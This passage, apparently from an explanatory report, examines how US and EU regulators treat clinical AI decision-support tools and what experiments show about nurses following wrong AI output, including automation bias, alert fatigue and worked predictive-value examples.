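The FDA wants manufacturers to consider testing rare situations in which an error could cause serious harm, such as an ill patient with a low score. The test script could give each nurse several patients with correct scores and one like the man in bed 2, and define success beforehand, for example as examining him and calling for help. But the FDA's 2016 guidance does not explicitly tell manufacturers to include wrong output in the test, and its examples are devices such as blood glucose meters and defibrillators. A manufacturer that left wrong scores out of its hazard analysis could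 run the whole test with correct ones.

Suppose that four of the 15 nurses leave the man in bed 2 without calling anyone. The FDA sets no pass mark. The test team interviews every nurse afterwards to find out which part of the interface contributed to each error and whether a change would prevent it. One may not have noticed that his breathing rate was hours old, which is a fault of the display. Another may have thought "low risk" meant that a doctor had reviewed him, which is a fault of the wording. The third saw that he was grey but expected the surgeon to reply that the score was low, as doctors at the London hospital had told nurses. A new screen would do little for her, because the problem is how the hospital uses the score. The fourth cannot explain why she didn't call, which the FDA warns sometimes happens.

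The manufacturer then changes the design and tests the changed parts again. Promising more training or a fix in the next version is not enough. Serious errors can remain only if the manufacturer shows that it cannot practicably reduce them further and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. This standard is stricter than the one used in most published usability research, including the Korean test, whose success goal allowed some failures on a critical task. An FDA reviewer would want to know why those nurses failed and what the manufacturer had changed.

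Manufacturers selling in several countries usually follow the international standard, IEC 62366-1, which describes much the same process. It requires them to specify the users and settings, identify the scenarios in which a use error could cause harm, evaluate the design as it develops, and finish with a summative evaluation of the scenarios they select. It sets no minimum number of participants. It also separates use errors from abnormal use, such as deliberate sabotage, for which the interface designer is not responsible, but a tired nurse trusting a low score is well within normal use.

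### What goes into the submission

Doing this work is separate from submitting it to the FDA. On 29 May 2026, the FDA published final guidance on the human factors information that manufacturers should include when they apply to market a device (Federal Register, 2026). The agency was to start using the guidance on 1 August 2026, according to the transcript of an online event for industry, FDA's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026). The 2016 guidance remains in place.

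Submissions now fall into three categories. Category 1 needs only a conclusion and a short summary. In Category 2 the manufacturer also describes the users, settings, interface and known use problems, and explains why it is not submitting a new validation test. Category 3 calls for the full report, including the risk analysis and the test results. Four questions, or Decision Points, determine the category:

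- A. Is this a change to an existing device, or a new device with much the same interface as one the manufacturer already sells? If so, go to B. If not, go to C.
- B. Has anything changed in the interface, users, uses, settings, training or labelling? If not, the submission is Category 1. If so, go to C.
- C. Does a new device have critical tasks, or does the change add or affect any? If not, the submission is Category 2. If so, go to D.
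- D. Considering the interface's history of use, its complexity and the existing risk controls, should the manufacturer submit new validation data? If not, the submission is Category 2. If so, it is Category 3.

Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, points out that Decision Point D was not in the 2022 draft. Under the draft, new or affected critical tasks were enough to put a submission in Category 3. Now a manufacturer can acknowledge that its device has critical tasks and still argue that no new test results are needed. The FDA's example is a single-use blood lancet with a self-retracting blade, a simple device that resembles lancets sold for years.

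The night nurse's score has several critical tasks, so its category depends on point D. The manufacturer could cite the long history of early warning scores and a screen that shows little more than a number and a colour. But nurses usually can't check a learned score by hand, so the safety record of fixed scores is weak evidence that a learned one is safe. Fiala and Maiorana also list monitoring among the functions that make an interface complex and a validation test likely to be necessary. Category 3 therefore seems right for a new learned score, though Fiala called D the point with the most discretion, and reviewers may disagree.

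In the FDA's example for Category 1, which is more troubling for AI tools, a manufacturer improves the algorithm in software that detects gut lesions, leaves the interface unchanged, and submits no new human factors test data. That is reasonable if users treat the new output as they treated the old. But an update to a deterioration score can change which patients it misses or how often it raises a false alarm, even if the interface stays the same. Nurses who had learned when to distrust the old version would have to learn again. If the manufacturer also changed the instructions or the stated accuracy, the answer at B would be yes and the manufacturer would continue to the next question.

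The categories determine what the manufacturer submits, but a Category 1 device must meet the same design and testing standard as a Category 3 device. FDA staff stressed this at the event and said that they do not automatically exempt any type of device from human factors work or automatically require it. Lenz, a device specialist at a law firm, expects reviewers to keep asking for test results and inspectors to look more closely at manufacturers' files.

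### Which decision support is exempt?

In December 2016 the US Congress took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a device. The software has to meet all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
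3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition.
4. Its purpose is to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it when deciding about a patient.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency currently interprets these criteria. Registered nurses and licensed practical nurses count as health care professionals. Software that gives recommendations to patients or family carers remains a device.

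The fourth criterion protects clinical judgement. The FDA recommends that manufacturers meet it by stating who should use the software, for which patients, and which data it uses. They should also explain in plain language how they developed and tested the algorithm, so that users can tell whether the results apply to their own patients. For each patient, the software should show the relevant facts and anything missing or unexpected in the data. A nurse might read about the algorithm only once, during training. At the bedside, she needs the information about her patient, such as a note that nobody has recorded his breathing rate since the afternoon.

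The FDA does not accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. Its reasoning is based on automation bias. The passage on this bias, reproduced in Innolitics' transcript of the guidance, *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), covers errors of commission and omission and states that the bias increases when action is urgent. The FDA adds that "in some cases, developers may need to perform usability testing" to find out whether their software meets the criterion, but it does not specify the cases or the test.

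The September 2022 version was stricter in some respects. *FDA Issues Final Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance*, a summary by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte, says that version brought many products that had previously counted as exempt under FDA oversight. The 2022 version treated time-critical software as failing the third criterion, but in January 2026 the FDA moved this point to the fourth. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach is unchanged and that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical". The National Law Review noted that the new text still tied time-critical software to the third criterion in at least one place, and on 29 January the FDA reissued the guidance with a correction. Several examples in the corrected version still cite both criteria.

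In a larger change, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules on software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other requirements. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026* describes this as a new policy. The FDA still reads the third criterion as covering options but not a specific directive. One of its examples of software covered by the new policy predicts a patient's future risk of heart attack or stroke from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The FDA will regulate the same software as a device if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. Deterioration scores usually look hours ahead, so they are regulated as devices too.

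### A sepsis alert, a wound-image reader and a record summary

A sepsis alert is the clearest example of a tool that the FDA classes as a device. The FDA lists software that analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and raises an alarm. This software gives a specific diagnostic output and supports a time-critical decision, so it would still be a device if it had a screen explaining the alert.

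Another of the FDA's examples in the Innolitics transcript resembles the night nurse's score. The software takes hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings from the record, looks for signs of deterioration and alerts staff. The FDA treats these readings as a pattern, so the software also fails the first criterion. A score based on vital signs that an assistant takes every six hours might pass that criterion, since occasional readings do not normally form a pattern. It would still have to overcome the FDA's objection to software used for urgent decisions.

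A wound-image reader is a device for a different reason. The FDA counts any picture taken for a medical purpose as a medical image, and software that only measures something in the picture is analysing it. Under the first criterion, this makes the software a device even if the nurse has plenty of time to compare its label with the wound. If she typed in a description of the wound herself and the software listed suitable dressings from a guideline, it could be exempt, even though it might lead her to the same wrong dressing.

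A record summary can be exempt. The FDA includes patient data reports and summaries, such as discharge papers, among the functions that meet the third criterion. It also accepts software that drafts a summary of a radiologist's written findings for a professional to review, revise and finalise. If a summary contains recommendations, it must also meet the fourth criterion, and the FDA expects the basis for those recommendations not to omit material information. This is difficult to ensure in AI-written text because omissions are hard to see. A program that also reads the record for signs of sepsis and raises an alarm has a device function, which the FDA would assess separately from the summary.

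FDA guidance explains how the agency interprets the law. Manufacturers are the first to decide whether their own software is exempt, so some sepsis alerts now running in hospitals may not have been through FDA review.

### The European rules

The EU has no counterpart to the four criteria. Under its 2017 Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosing, monitoring or predicting disease, but not if it only stores, sends or searches records. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls in class IIa or higher, so a notified body, which is an independent organisation, must assess it before sale. The Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of use error and to consider users' knowledge, training and working conditions. It doesn't set a number of participants for usability tests, and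 manufacturers commonly use IEC 62366-1 to show compliance.

The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI that it classes as high-risk, which includes AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs a notified body's assessment. Article 14 requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on output automatically or too much. Article 26 requires hospitals to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

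These duties are not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the AI Act lists by name, including systems for triaging emergency patients. The later date applies to AI in products that already need third-party assessment under other EU laws, which includes most medical device software, such as deterioration scores and wound-image readers. Until then, manufacturers in Europe must address over-reliance mainly as a use-related risk under device law.

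Article 14 also leaves open how a manufacturer could show compliance. A warning that the score may be wrong could make a nurse aware of automation bias, but she might still rely on a wrong score and walk past the patient in bed 2. Only a test in which the score is wrong would show whether she does.

### Who tests the exempt tools?

When software falls outside US device law, that law doesn't require anyone to carry out the process in the 2016 guidance. The vendor may still test the software with nurses, and so may the hospital before switching it on. In many hospitals, such functions arrive with the electronic health record or in an update to it. A hospital that would run a trial of a new infusion pump may not test a new summary button, because it may not see the button as a purchase.

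There are good reasons for the exemption. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) links the January guidance to the agency's wish to promote wider use of these products and speed them to market. Testing takes money and time, which small vendors and hospitals that write their own software would find hardest to spare. It would make little sense to recruit 45 people to test a program that reminds nurses about vaccinations, and to recruit more whenever the vendor reworded the reminder. A professional can also check the software's recommendation and reject it before it affects the patient.

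The last of these reasons matters most legally, and it is the least secure. Under the fourth criterion, the manufacturer has to intend that the nurse can review the basis for a recommendation, but it can learn whether she does so on a busy shift only by watching nurses. The FDA also ties urgency to the decision that the software supports, but nurses run short of time for other reasons. For example, reading a handover summary is not an emergency, but a nurse who takes over five patients may have only a few minutes to read all five summaries.

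Reviewing a summary is also harder than reviewing a list of treatment options. If the summary leaves out the bowel operation that the man in bed 2 had three days ago, nothing on the screen looks wrong. The nurse would have to read the record to find the omission, and the summary was supposed to save her that work. The primary care doctors overlooked about two-thirds of the errors in AI-drafted replies even though they could review every draft and were not dealing with emergencies.

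The arguments about speed and cost are convincing for reminders, reference material and simple checks for drug interactions, where the nurse can see the rule and easily spot an error, but they are much weaker for AI-written summaries. A vendor or hospital could learn a good deal by giving a dozen nurses a few summaries with important facts missing. This would take a few days and require no submission.

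## What do nurses decide when the AI is wrong?

Few researchers have deliberately given nurses wrong AI output and recorded their decisions. The largest experiment, at Ohio State University, used predictions of patient deterioration. A German group used labels on wound images, and another American team used written diagnoses. Participants in all three experiments often followed the wrong output, but it is harder to tell how many of their errors the AI caused.

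### A misleading prediction in intensive care

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, who are engineers at Ohio State, published their experiment in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. They recruited 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. The students were mostly undergraduates with varying amounts of clinical training, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), a press release. In a remote-monitoring scenario, each participant reviewed ten historical cases from intensive care. The screen always showed the patient's demographics, vital signs and laboratory results. There were four conditions:

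- this information with no AI
- the same information with an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- the same information with AI annotations that highlighted the data relevant to the patient's condition
- the same information with both the prediction and the annotations

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes a study in which participants rated their concern about each patient on a scale up to 10. Good judgement meant high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the others. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most correct and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

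These percentages compare the change in nurses' concern with how well nurses distinguished emergencies from non-emergencies without AI. They do not count right and wrong decisions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that nurses without AI rated their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 3 for other patients, a gap of 4 points. If a correct prediction raises concern about an emergency patient by 2.4 points, that is an improvement of 60%. If a misleading prediction lowers it by 4 points, judgement is 100% worse, and the nurse is no more concerned about the emergency patient than she would normally be about a stable one. A fall of 110% lowers her rating to 2.6, which is below the average that nurses without AI gave non-emergency patients.

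The researchers report mistakes of this kind, with nurses taking emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. Some of these cases had been easy for nurses working without AI but difficult for the algorithm. The same could happen to the night nurse with five patients. She might recognise that the man in bed 2 is ill from his record and her own observations alone, but miss it if she also sees a low score.

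Adding annotations to the prediction did not significantly change the results, even when the highlighted data did not support the prediction. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. Rayo told Ohio State University that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect of the annotations.

Morey, Rayo and Woods also conclude from further analyses that participants did not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong. They believe the AI changed how nurses thought about the patients, and that the nurses were not being lazy or knowingly leaving the decision to the software. The first conclusion is well supported, but the explanation is less certain. A nurse who reinterprets a rising heart rate as harmless and a nurse who simply moves her rating towards the percentage on the screen may both enter a 3. The ratings also recorded concern rather than decisions, so some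 participants who were less concerned might still have gone to check on the patient or called a colleague.

### Wrong labels on wound images

The German experiments used a simpler task. Participants looked at photographs of chronic wounds and decided whether the edge was macerated, meaning soft and swollen from prolonged contact with fluid. *Automation Bias in AI-Decision Support* (Kücking, Hübner and colleagues, 2024) analysed complete answers from 133 nurses and 77 physicians. Each participant assessed six images without AI and then six with an AI recommendation. Half of the recommendations were wrong. The researchers told participants that they would see recommendations, but not that these could be wrong.

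| Group | Share of wrong recommendations accepted |
|---|---|
| Nurses | 39.4% |
| Physicians | 37.5% |
| With certified wound care training | 29.1% |
| Without certified wound care training | 45.8% |
| Women | 34.3% |
| Men | 44.4% |

Each person saw only three wrong recommendations, so the average nurse accepted about 1.2 of them. "Not sure" counted as half an acceptance.

The difference between nurses and physicians is tiny in the table, but adjusting for training, unaided performance and other characteristics increased it to nine percentage points and made it statistically significant. This is possibly because a larger share of the nurses had wound care training, which would have lowered their raw average.

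Participants who considered the system more effective, efficient and useful accepted more of its wrong recommendations. Kücking and colleagues suggest that trust in the system may make people more susceptible to its errors. But participants rated the system after they had seen all the images, so accepting its recommendations could also have raised their ratings. Someone who had agreed with every recommendation had no reason to think any of them was wrong, and might well have rated the system highly as a result.

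*Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making* (Kücking, Busch and colleagues, 2026) covers 223 physicians and nurses who did the same kind of task. Its main result is an odds ratio of 10 for making a correct decision when the recommendation was correct, compared with when it was wrong. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so this does not mean that people were right ten times as often. If a nurse is right half the time when the advice is wrong, her odds are 1 to 1. With correct advice, her odds would be 10 to 1, and she would be right 10 times out of 11, or 91% of the time.

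The 223 participants made 1,338 decisions, or six each, which suggests that the odds ratio compares correct advice with wrong advice and leaves out the unaided images. If a nurse is right half the time without AI, and correct advice improves her odds by the same factor as wrong advice worsens them, then with that odds ratio she will be right 76% of the time with correct advice and 24% with wrong advice. If she gets equal amounts of each, her average stays at 50%, which is consistent with the study's finding that introducing AI had no clear overall effect compared with baseline.

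The two papers may not report independent findings. The same group used the same task and two-part design with samples of similar size, so some or all of the participants could be the same people. Without evidence that the samples are separate, it is safer to treat the papers as two analyses of one experiment.

The 2026 analysis found no significant effect of profession, but it measured something different from the 2024 paper. The 2024 paper looked only at responses to wrong recommendations, while the 2026 paper looked at correct decisions with both correct and wrong advice. Physicians who were more sceptical of all recommendations would do better on the first measure but might gain nothing on the second, because they would also reject correct advice. *Potentials and Pitfalls of AI in Wound Care*, a conference poster by Busch, Kücking and Hübner that cites both papers, still lists being a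 physician among the characteristics that make people more resistant to wrong AI output. The evidence for that is thin, so a hospital would have little reason to treat nurses as the more susceptible profession.

### How many errors would nurses have made alone?

A nurse who accepts a wrong label may have judged the wound the same way herself, so the 39.4% includes errors that nurses would have made without AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) avoids this problem by counting over-reliance only when a person's first answer was right and they changed it to match wrong advice. If the first answer already matched the advice, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI.

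The German group's unaided results give a rough estimate of how many errors the AI added. In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence* (Kücking, Hübner and Busch, 2025), 481 health professionals assessed 30 wound images without AI and were right 79.3% of the time.

| Group | Errors without AI (2025) | Wrong recommendations accepted (2024) | Difference |
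|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 20.7% | 38.7% | 18 points |
| With wound care qualification | 15.0% | 29.1% | 14 points |
| Without wound care qualification | 26.8% | 45.8% | 19 points |

On these figures, participants would have made slightly more than half of the errors without the AI. The estimate is crude because the two studies recruited participants separately and defined the wound care qualification slightly differently. Experts had also agreed unanimously on all 30 images in the 2025 study. If the images in the 2024 study were harder, people would have made more errors on them without help, and the AI was responsible for fewer than this estimate implies. The 2024 participants' unaided scores would be a better comparison, but that paper uses them only as a predictor in its regression.

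The Ohio State experiment does not have this problem because its results are relative to unaided judgement. Several experiments with other professions also measured the effect of wrong advice relative to unaided judgement, and their results vary widely. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making Under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images. Wrong advice overturned an initially correct estimate in only 7% of cases. Time pressure made the bias more severe when it occurred, but not more frequent. McKnight's Senior Living reports an experiment in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was 73.0% without AI and fell by 11.3 percentage points when they were shown systematically biased AI predictions.

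The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment at the other extreme, in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested categories that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which made the system look credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists' accuracy was 79.7% when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong.

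A hospital can't assume a standard amount of automation bias for a new tool. A pathologist who has just made her own estimate can compare it with the tool's advice, but a radiologist who sees the suggested category together with the image may never form an independent opinion. A night nurse who reads the scores before seeing her patients is more like the radiologist.

### Accepting a written diagnosis

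*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) tested how 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians from a paid online panel responded to advice written by a language model. Each participant read 21 short descriptions of fictional patients, each with a diagnosis and a recommendation, and accepted or rejected the advice. The researchers had deliberately made 11 of the recommendations wrong. After each decision, participants learned whether the advice had been correct and won or lost ten points.

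Participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones. Half of the participants had only 45 seconds per case, and the researchers counted 50 unrecorded answers from this group as rejections. Without those answers, the figures are 52% and 13%. Participants could distinguish good advice from bad to some extent, since about 66% of their decisions were right, compared with the 52% they would have got right by rejecting every recommendation.

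Surprisingly, the nurses accepted half of the wrong advice even though the feedback kept revealing errors. They rated their trust in wrong recommendations about 0.8 points lower than in correct ones on a seven-point scale. That gap would look reassuring in a survey that didn't also measure their decisions.

However, the task was not typical nursing work, because registered nurses don't ordinarily diagnose primary care patients by themselves. A nurse who doesn't know enough to dispute a diagnosis has a different problem from one who ignores what she can see. The experiment also had no unaided condition, so nobody knows how many of these cases the participants would have got wrong without AI. Choudhury and colleagues call it a pilot and acknowledge that only one physician reviewed the cases and that nobody verified that participants were nurses or physicians.

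Some professionals rely on AI too little. Choudhury and colleagues contrast their result with a 2025 experiment by Küper and colleagues, in which dermatologists classified images and mostly kept to their own judgement. *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts* sorted 239 registered nurses at a Romanian hospital into 27% who tended to over-trust AI, 41% with balanced trust and 32% who resisted it. The questionnaires asked what nurses intended to do, so these groups don't show how often the nurses would accept a wrong alert. But they suggest that an average acceptance rate can combine nurses who believe most alerts with nurses who believe few, and the two groups would need different help.

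### Does experience protect?

The studies seem to disagree about whether experience helps. Morey, Rayo and Woods write in AI Frontiers that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI tools reliably predicts who will recover from AI mistakes. But their latest experiment included only 12 licensed nurses, so while it could compare students at different stages of training, it provides little evidence about whether a nurse with twenty years on surgical wards would do better.

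The German results on experience are mixed. In the 2026 analysis, people with longer work experience had 1.89 times the odds of a correct decision. The 2025 study found that experience had no effect on unaided accuracy once the researchers allowed for qualifications and self-confidence. The 2024 paper did not include years of experience but found no effect of age.

The odds ratio of 1.89 is for correct decisions across both right and wrong advice, so experienced staff may have done better simply because they knew more about wounds. It therefore doesn't establish that they are less susceptible to wrong recommendations, although *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) cites it as evidence that they are.

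Choudhury and colleagues found that wrong recommendations reduced trust more among participants with more than ten years' experience. They treat this result as exploratory, and it concerns trust, not whether participants accepted the recommendations. Among radiologists, experience clearly helped but did not prevent a large loss of accuracy. When the suggested category was wrong, the accuracy of the most experienced readers in Dratsch and colleagues' study fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, a smaller drop than the beginners'.

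Skill at the specific task predicts resistance to wrong AI advice more consistently than years of work do. In the 2024 wound study, people who had done better on the first six images accepted fewer wrong recommendations, as did those with certified wound care training. A nurse who knows what maceration looks like can spot a wrong label that a nurse with twenty years in other specialties may miss. The same is probably true of deterioration. For the man in bed 2, experience with patients after bowel surgery is likely to help more than seniority.

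The training was not assigned at random. Nurses who choose a wound care course may already be more interested in wounds and more confident in their own assessments, so the difference of 17 percentage points does not measure the effect of a course. The difference between men and women appears in both the 2024 and 2026 analyses, but the researchers had not expected it and could only guess at the reason.

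The group also points out that people without specialist training have the most to gain from a wound-image classifier but are also the most likely to accept its mistakes. A wound specialist could correct the tool but needs it less.

### Do the experiments exaggerate the problem?

There are good reasons to suspect that they do. Most of the Ohio State participants were students. In all three experiments with nurses, participants judged records, photographs or written descriptions rather than a patient in front of them. In the German and written-diagnosis experiments, about half of the advice was wrong, and no hospital would knowingly buy a tool with that error rate.

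Rayo told Ohio State University that having 462 participants, compared with 20 to 30 in most of the team's studies, gave the researchers high confidence in their findings. He also described the participants as a target population for such tools. A large sample makes the estimate for students more precise, but it doesn't show how experienced nurses would perform. Evidence from radiography suggests that experience may matter. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points among all participants and by 9.6 points among students. The Ohio State figures may therefore be too high for experienced staff. They are more relevant to new graduates, who also work night shifts.

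Kücking and colleagues acknowledge that using photographs in a simulated setting is a limitation. They deliberately left out workload, time pressure and high cognitive demand to isolate the influence of the participants' own characteristics. Earlier research links these pressures to more automation bias, so the problem could be worse on the ward than in their experiment.

The high rate of wrong advice greatly increases the total number of errors that people make with the tool, but it probably makes them less likely to accept any particular piece of wrong advice, because they have more chances to notice that the tool is unreliable. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment with physicians and advanced practice providers, included only three wrong recommendations out of 12 because of concern that more would make participants distrust the system.

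An AI's accuracy may have little effect on how often people accept its advice. Tajima reanalysed an experiment in which laypeople predicted whether speed-daters would want to meet again. The laypeople agreed with an AI model 64% of the time when it was designed to be right in half of the cases, and 66% of the time when it was designed to be right in 80%. Tajima used these and similar data from laypeople to calibrate a simulation of nurses' reliance on AI, because comparable data from nurses were not available.

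The effect on total errors is large, and the wound studies allow a rough calculation. Let w be the share of recommendations that are wrong:

overall error rate = (1 − w) × error rate with correct advice + w × error rate with wrong advice

In the 2024 study, participants accepted 38.7% of wrong recommendations, so they resisted 61.3%. Applying the odds ratio of 10 to this figure gives a success rate of about 94.1% with correct advice, or an error rate of 5.9%. The same participants would then make the following errors with more accurate tools:

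| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Estimated errors with AI |
|---|---|
| 50%, as in the experiment | 22% |
| 23%, as for the group's classifier in an earlier test | 13% |
| 10%, as for the classifier on the 30 clear images | 9% |

Without AI, participants in the 2025 study made errors on 21% of images. The experiment's artificial error rate therefore seems to cancel out the tool's benefit, while a classifier that was wrong 10% of the time might reduce errors by more than half. This reasoning assumes that people accept wrong advice equally often when it is rare, and it combines results from studies with different images. But it shows that a tool can help on average even if people accept 39% of its wrong advice.

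Morey, Rayo and Woods would object to relying on the average, because it can hide rare but severe failures. In their method, Joint Activity Testing, testers look separately at cases where the AI does well, badly and in between. The objection is stronger for deterioration scores than for wound labels. A wrong label for a wound edge might lead to the wrong dressing for a few days, but a falsely low score for a patient with a serious infection might delay treatment that he needs within hours. He could die as a result, even if the score reduced the nurse's errors overall.

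The experiments' lack of real patients is the hardest limitation to assess. The nurse at bed 2 can see that the man is grey and hear that his pain is worse, and this could well outweigh a low score on a screen. But she has four other patients, and the low score is a reason to see him last. The experiments could not measure this effect on the order of visits because every participant had to look at every case.

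## How do over-reliance and forced compliance arise during a shift?

In the experiments, participants' only task was to judge an output that was wrong. On a ward, an alert has to reach a nurse who is busy with another patient, and the process can fail at several points between the alert and the nurse's note in the record.

### From the alert to the chart

A night nurse is helping the patient in bed 1 to the toilet when the score for the man in bed 4, who is losing blood, passes the alert threshold. The phone in her pocket buzzes. If she doesn't feel it, she misses the alert, but not because she trusts the tool too much or too little. If she reads it, assumes it is a false alarm like the last few and carries on, that is under-reliance. She might also silence the phone, intend to go in five minutes, and forget. The hospital's log would probably look the same in the last two cases.

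Even if the nurse goes to bed 4, her expectations may keep her examination from showing whether the alert is true. After several false alarms, she may ask the patient how he feels, hear that he is fine and leave, so she can under-rely on the alert even after responding to it. At bed 5, the high score could make the woman's usual breathlessness look new, much as predictions changed participants' concern in the Ohio State experiment.

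The nurse then acts, escalates or overrides. If she calls the outreach team to the woman in bed 5, she makes an error of commission and may delay the team's visit to bed 4. Escalation also involves a second person who may rely on the score. If she rings the surgeon about the man in bed 2 and he replies that the score is low, she has made no error, but the patient still gets no help.

The last step is documentation, where agreeing with the tool is often less work than disagreeing. TechTarget reports that in the Black Book survey, 57% of nurses said they had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, and 58% spent more time explaining their decisions to managers or to quality, IT and compliance staff. This gives a tired nurse a reason to follow an alert even if she doesn't believe it. The survey also found that 52% of nurses had changed the timing of their documentation or the order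 of care to avoid negative flags. Doing this with vital signs also changes the data used to calculate a deterioration score.

An error of omission can occur without any of these steps, because no alert starts them. The score for the man in bed 2 stays low and the phone stays silent. The nurse may see the low score and decide that he can wait, which is automation bias. She may also reach him just as late without ever looking at his score, because alerts have sent her to beds 4 and 5, but that is not automation bias.

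### Six false alerts for every true one

A hypothetical example shows why nurses can easily learn both to ignore alerts and to trust silence. Suppose a hospital runs a deterioration score for 1,000 patient-days, and patients deteriorate on 2% of them. The score raises an alert for 80% of the deteriorations (its sensitivity) and stays silent on 90% of the uneventful days (its specificity).

| | Patient deteriorates | Patient does not | Total |
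|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alert | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 114 alerts are true, a positive predictive value of 14%. Most are false because uneventful days are so common that even the small share that trigger alerts outnumbers the deteriorations. A vendor could truthfully quote the same sensitivity and specificity to a unit where patients deteriorated on 10% of days, but there the score would raise 80 true alerts and 90 false ones, a positive predictive value of 47%.

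A ward with 25 beds takes 40 days to reach 1,000 patient-days. If five nurses work each 12-hour shift, they work 400 nurse-shifts in that time. On average, a nurse gets an alert every three or four shifts, gets a true alert every 25 shifts, and has a patient deteriorate without an alert every 100 shifts. If she works three shifts a week, she gets a true alert about once every two months. Nurses on real wards may hear more alarms, since one patient's score can cross the threshold repeatedly and other equipment raises alarms too.

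These figures also help to explain alert fatigue. If alerts are independent, the chance that six in a row are all false is about 40%. A nurse who then begins to doubt the seventh has correctly noticed that most alerts are false. But if she dismissed every alert, she would be right 86% of the time and would ignore all 16 deteriorations that the tool detected. An opinion piece in American Nurse describes a nurse called Maria, who may be hypothetical. After three false alarms in a month, she starts to delay her response while she works out whether an alert is real.

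Checking alerts also takes time. If it takes ten minutes to assess a patient after an alert, nurses spend about an hour on false alerts for each true one. That hour may be worthwhile for a patient who is bleeding, but it leaves nurses less time for other patients.

The bottom row of the table shows how false reassurance arises. When there is no alert, the patient is fine on 882 of 886 days, or 99.5%. A nurse who stops looking closely at patients without alerts will seldom see a reason to change, because in this example she meets a deterioration without an alert only once or twice a year.

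The 99.5% is an average over all patients without alerts, most of whom look well, but the man in bed 2 is grey and restless. Suppose the nurse sees him and puts his chance of deteriorating at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. The tool gives no alert before 20% of deteriorations and on 90% of uneventful days, so the absence of an alert multiplies her odds by 0.2/0.9, or 0.22. His chance of deteriorating falls to 18%, which is still 40 times the average for patients without alerts. His risk is higher than 18% if the score tends to miss patients whose vital signs are still normal, as his are.

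Changing the threshold reduces one problem but worsens the other. If the hospital lowered it so that sensitivity rose to 90% and specificity fell to 80%, the score would miss two deteriorations instead of four, but it would raise 196 false alerts instead of 98, and only 8% of alerts would be true.

### Belief, lack of time and obligation

A nurse may follow a wrong output from an AI tool because she believes it, because she has no time to check it, or because a protocol or manager requires her to act on it. Only the first is automation bias, and each cause needs a different remedy.

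| Why she calls about bed 5 | What would have stopped the call | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| She believes the high score | Realising that this oxygen level is normal for this woman | A display or training that helps her recognise wrong output |
| She has no time to check it | Ten minutes with the woman and her old notes | Fewer alerts, more staff or a quicker way to check |
| The protocol obliges her to call | Permission not to call, since she already thinks the score is wrong | A rule that lets her decline, and protection when she does |

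Hospitals that misidentify why a nurse follows a score will waste their effort. A course on automation bias would teach nothing new to a nurse who already knows about it, and a nurse who agrees with the score would not use a right to override it. The causes can also combine. A nurse who never has time to check the scores may come to believe them because she never finds out which were wrong.

Errors of omission have similar causes. The nurse may trust the low score for the patient in bed 2, or alerts about other patients may take up her time. Obligation is a less obvious cause here, because few hospitals would forbid a nurse to look at a patient, but software can set the order of her work. At the Romanian hospital in *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, one tool reordered nurses' lists of tasks and observations by its estimate of how ill each patient was. A patient whose illness it underestimated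 would move down the list.

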